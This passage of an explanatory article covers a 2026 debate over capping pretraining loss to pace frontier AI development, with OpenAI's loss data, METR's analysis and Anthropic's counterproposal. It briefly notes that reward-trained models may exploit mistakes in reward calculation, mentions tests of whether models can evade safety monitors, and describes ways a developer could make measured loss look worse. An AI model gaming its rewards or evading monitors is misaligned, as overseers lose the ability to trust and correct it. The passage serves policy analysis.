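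OpenAI published its own losses to support the proposal, although they show competitors more clearly where it stands. METR, which evaluates AI models, analyzed these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability of the right token if the losses are in nats per token.

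| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki prefers loss mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities emerge mostly through better compression (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know which abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and developers may not be testing for them yet, since a benchmark covers only abilities that someone thought to test. Loss would also remain usable no matter how much of the research AI does.

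Another possible yardstick is the computing power used in training, but that ignores improvements in efficiency. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A limit on computing power could miss such gains in efficiency, but loss would reflect them if they came from better pretraining.

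Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they aren't tied to tests that developers can act on, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

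### The bend in early 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The first line makes the early decline look more even than it was. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three and a half years, and then barely moved until the recent acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss.

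Forecasts depend heavily on whether the new rate will last. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki's range begins, in less than five months. At the earlier rate, this would take nearly three years.

One simple explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used its spare computing power for a few successively larger runs. The timing fits, since five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra and outside estimates suggest the largest runs take three to four months.

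gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is definitely true. It relies partly on guesses about which models share the same pretraining. But if it is right, the decline could slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the bend would be poor evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release date, which would help separate two parts of gw's account. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, bigger runs explain the bend. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must have contributed. Even then, the plot couldn't distinguish improvements that people found from those that AI helped find.

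### Could the measurement be at fault?

Some of the shape could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o. If GPT-4 has a total loss of 910 nats on a 1,000-token passage, its loss is 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 950 tokens, a model with the same total loss would score 0.96 per token. GPT-4o's similar loss per token would then hide a real improvement. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't cause a bend in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

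OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. All the models predict the same text, so chance differences in its difficulty can't explain the whole trend. A bigger risk is that this code is unrepresentative. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that the bend might be an artifact, and pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall faster than their loss on other text.

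In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ivanov tested other companies' models, so the result can't rule out a peculiarity in OpenAI's code. OpenAI could test this directly by publishing losses for the same 13 models on several kinds of text, in bits per byte.

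### When capability rises and loss doesn't

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. He welcomes OpenAI's data and shares Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit.

Much of the case rests on comparisons between loss and a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version that also includes internal tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, Anthropic's version uses item response theory, a technique familiar from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a model doesn't have to take every test. In its usual form,

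expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. For a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 130 on the index would be expected to score 27%, and a model at 149 would be expected to score 71%.

Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report the same figures from Kaplan's article.

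| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Losses for the Claude models come from Anthropic's own test data, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

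The index isn't exact either. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its version of the scale, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's estimates are about as uncertain, the 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much too large to be noise.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining explains much of this gap, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In a typical setup, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. This can teach the model to work through a problem at length, check its steps and use tools. OpenAI's figures give the loss of the base model before reinforcement learning, so they don't reflect its effects.

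Measuring loss again after reinforcement learning probably wouldn't help much. Reinforcement learning rewards solving the problem, and a model can get better at that without getting better at predicting the next token of someone else's code. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss.

The drops in benchmark scores described in earlier sections have causes that act during pretraining or fine-tuning, such as a model switching strategies or learning from text in the wrong languages. These causes are not needed to explain why o3 outscores GPT-4.5, because the two models were trained differently after pretraining. Loss can still be informative for models with more similar later training. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 has both the lower loss and the higher index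 score.

### How much progress does loss miss?

Ivanov tried to measure how much capability improves without any change in loss. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula:

capability index = constant + b · loss + c · release date

The losses were adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. It implied that capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over a similar period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (35% to 75%).

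If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't assume that it would. Under a cap, companies could move money and researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed loss might rise faster than in these data. But further gains may eventually require better base models. The formula also can't show what caused the improvement, because the release date stands in for every change that loss doesn't capture.

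Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was on its plateau. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks, and this exception supports the idea that training methods mattered. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress there may have stayed steady because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such a restricted setup.

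The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have reached Anthropic later. Others attribute the 2025 speedup to coding agents helping with AI development. If nostalgebraist is right, the capability index has the same weakness as loss, because a sudden change may reflect one company catching up on a known method.

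The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two capability indices showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss depends on one prediction at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. A capability index could therefore rise steadily if base models improved faster in 2026 while the extra benefit from long reasoning grew more slowly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of research note that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

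### Problems with loss as a limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies can also use scaling laws to estimate a model's loss before they begin an expensive run. A capability index for the finished model is available only after the company has built the system that a limit might be meant to prevent.

Even so, Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan argues that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

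The second drawback is that developers can change the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Under a limit, a company that wanted to keep going would have a reason to make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be highly capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because the model gives that letter a probability of zero.

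Making a model underconfident would be harder to notice. In the earlier two-option example, a model with 90% accuracy has a loss of 0.33 if its confidence is 0.9, and 0.55 if it is 0.6. Its answers are the same in both cases, and the company could restore the original confidence later. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors might catch such tricks by inspecting the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Auditors would find it harder to judge a company that had an ordinary technical reason to change its tokenizer or stop training on next-token prediction.

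Honestly measured losses can also mislead. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. To make losses comparable, companies would have to report bits per byte on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set.

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a cap on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, perhaps with smaller base models, and this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. A model trained to earn rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in how the reward is calculated. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable models even if the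 cap remained.

A pause in large pretraining runs also wouldn't stop companies from finding better ways to train. Once the limit ended, or if somebody broke it or stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer a rule that also restricted research on pretraining methods. On balance, they still support a loss limit, because even a temporary delay would provide more time and companies could strengthen the standard later. The limit neglects reinforcement learning, which they see as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one.

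### Anthropic's alternative

Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with three kinds of measurement: a capability score for the model after all its training, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could check models the public can't use. Amodei has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, companies wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

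These measurements address Kaplan's main objection because they would reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring also concern a specific danger, while loss doesn't directly show whether a model is safe. But benchmarks become obsolete, and a capability score covers only the abilities its benchmarks test, which is the problem Pachocki hoped to avoid. It is also hard to estimate how much AI speeds up research, since nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without it. oaoage reports that Anthropic calls its own evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says that a reliable science of alignment doesn't yet exist.

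The two companies disagree less than a choice between loss and benchmarks would suggest. Pachocki's limits already allow for other measurements, and Kaplan supports sharing loss data. In a response published on 6 December, Lorica argues that how much model development AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company has crossed a limit, and they support his proposal only if a reasonable third party does.
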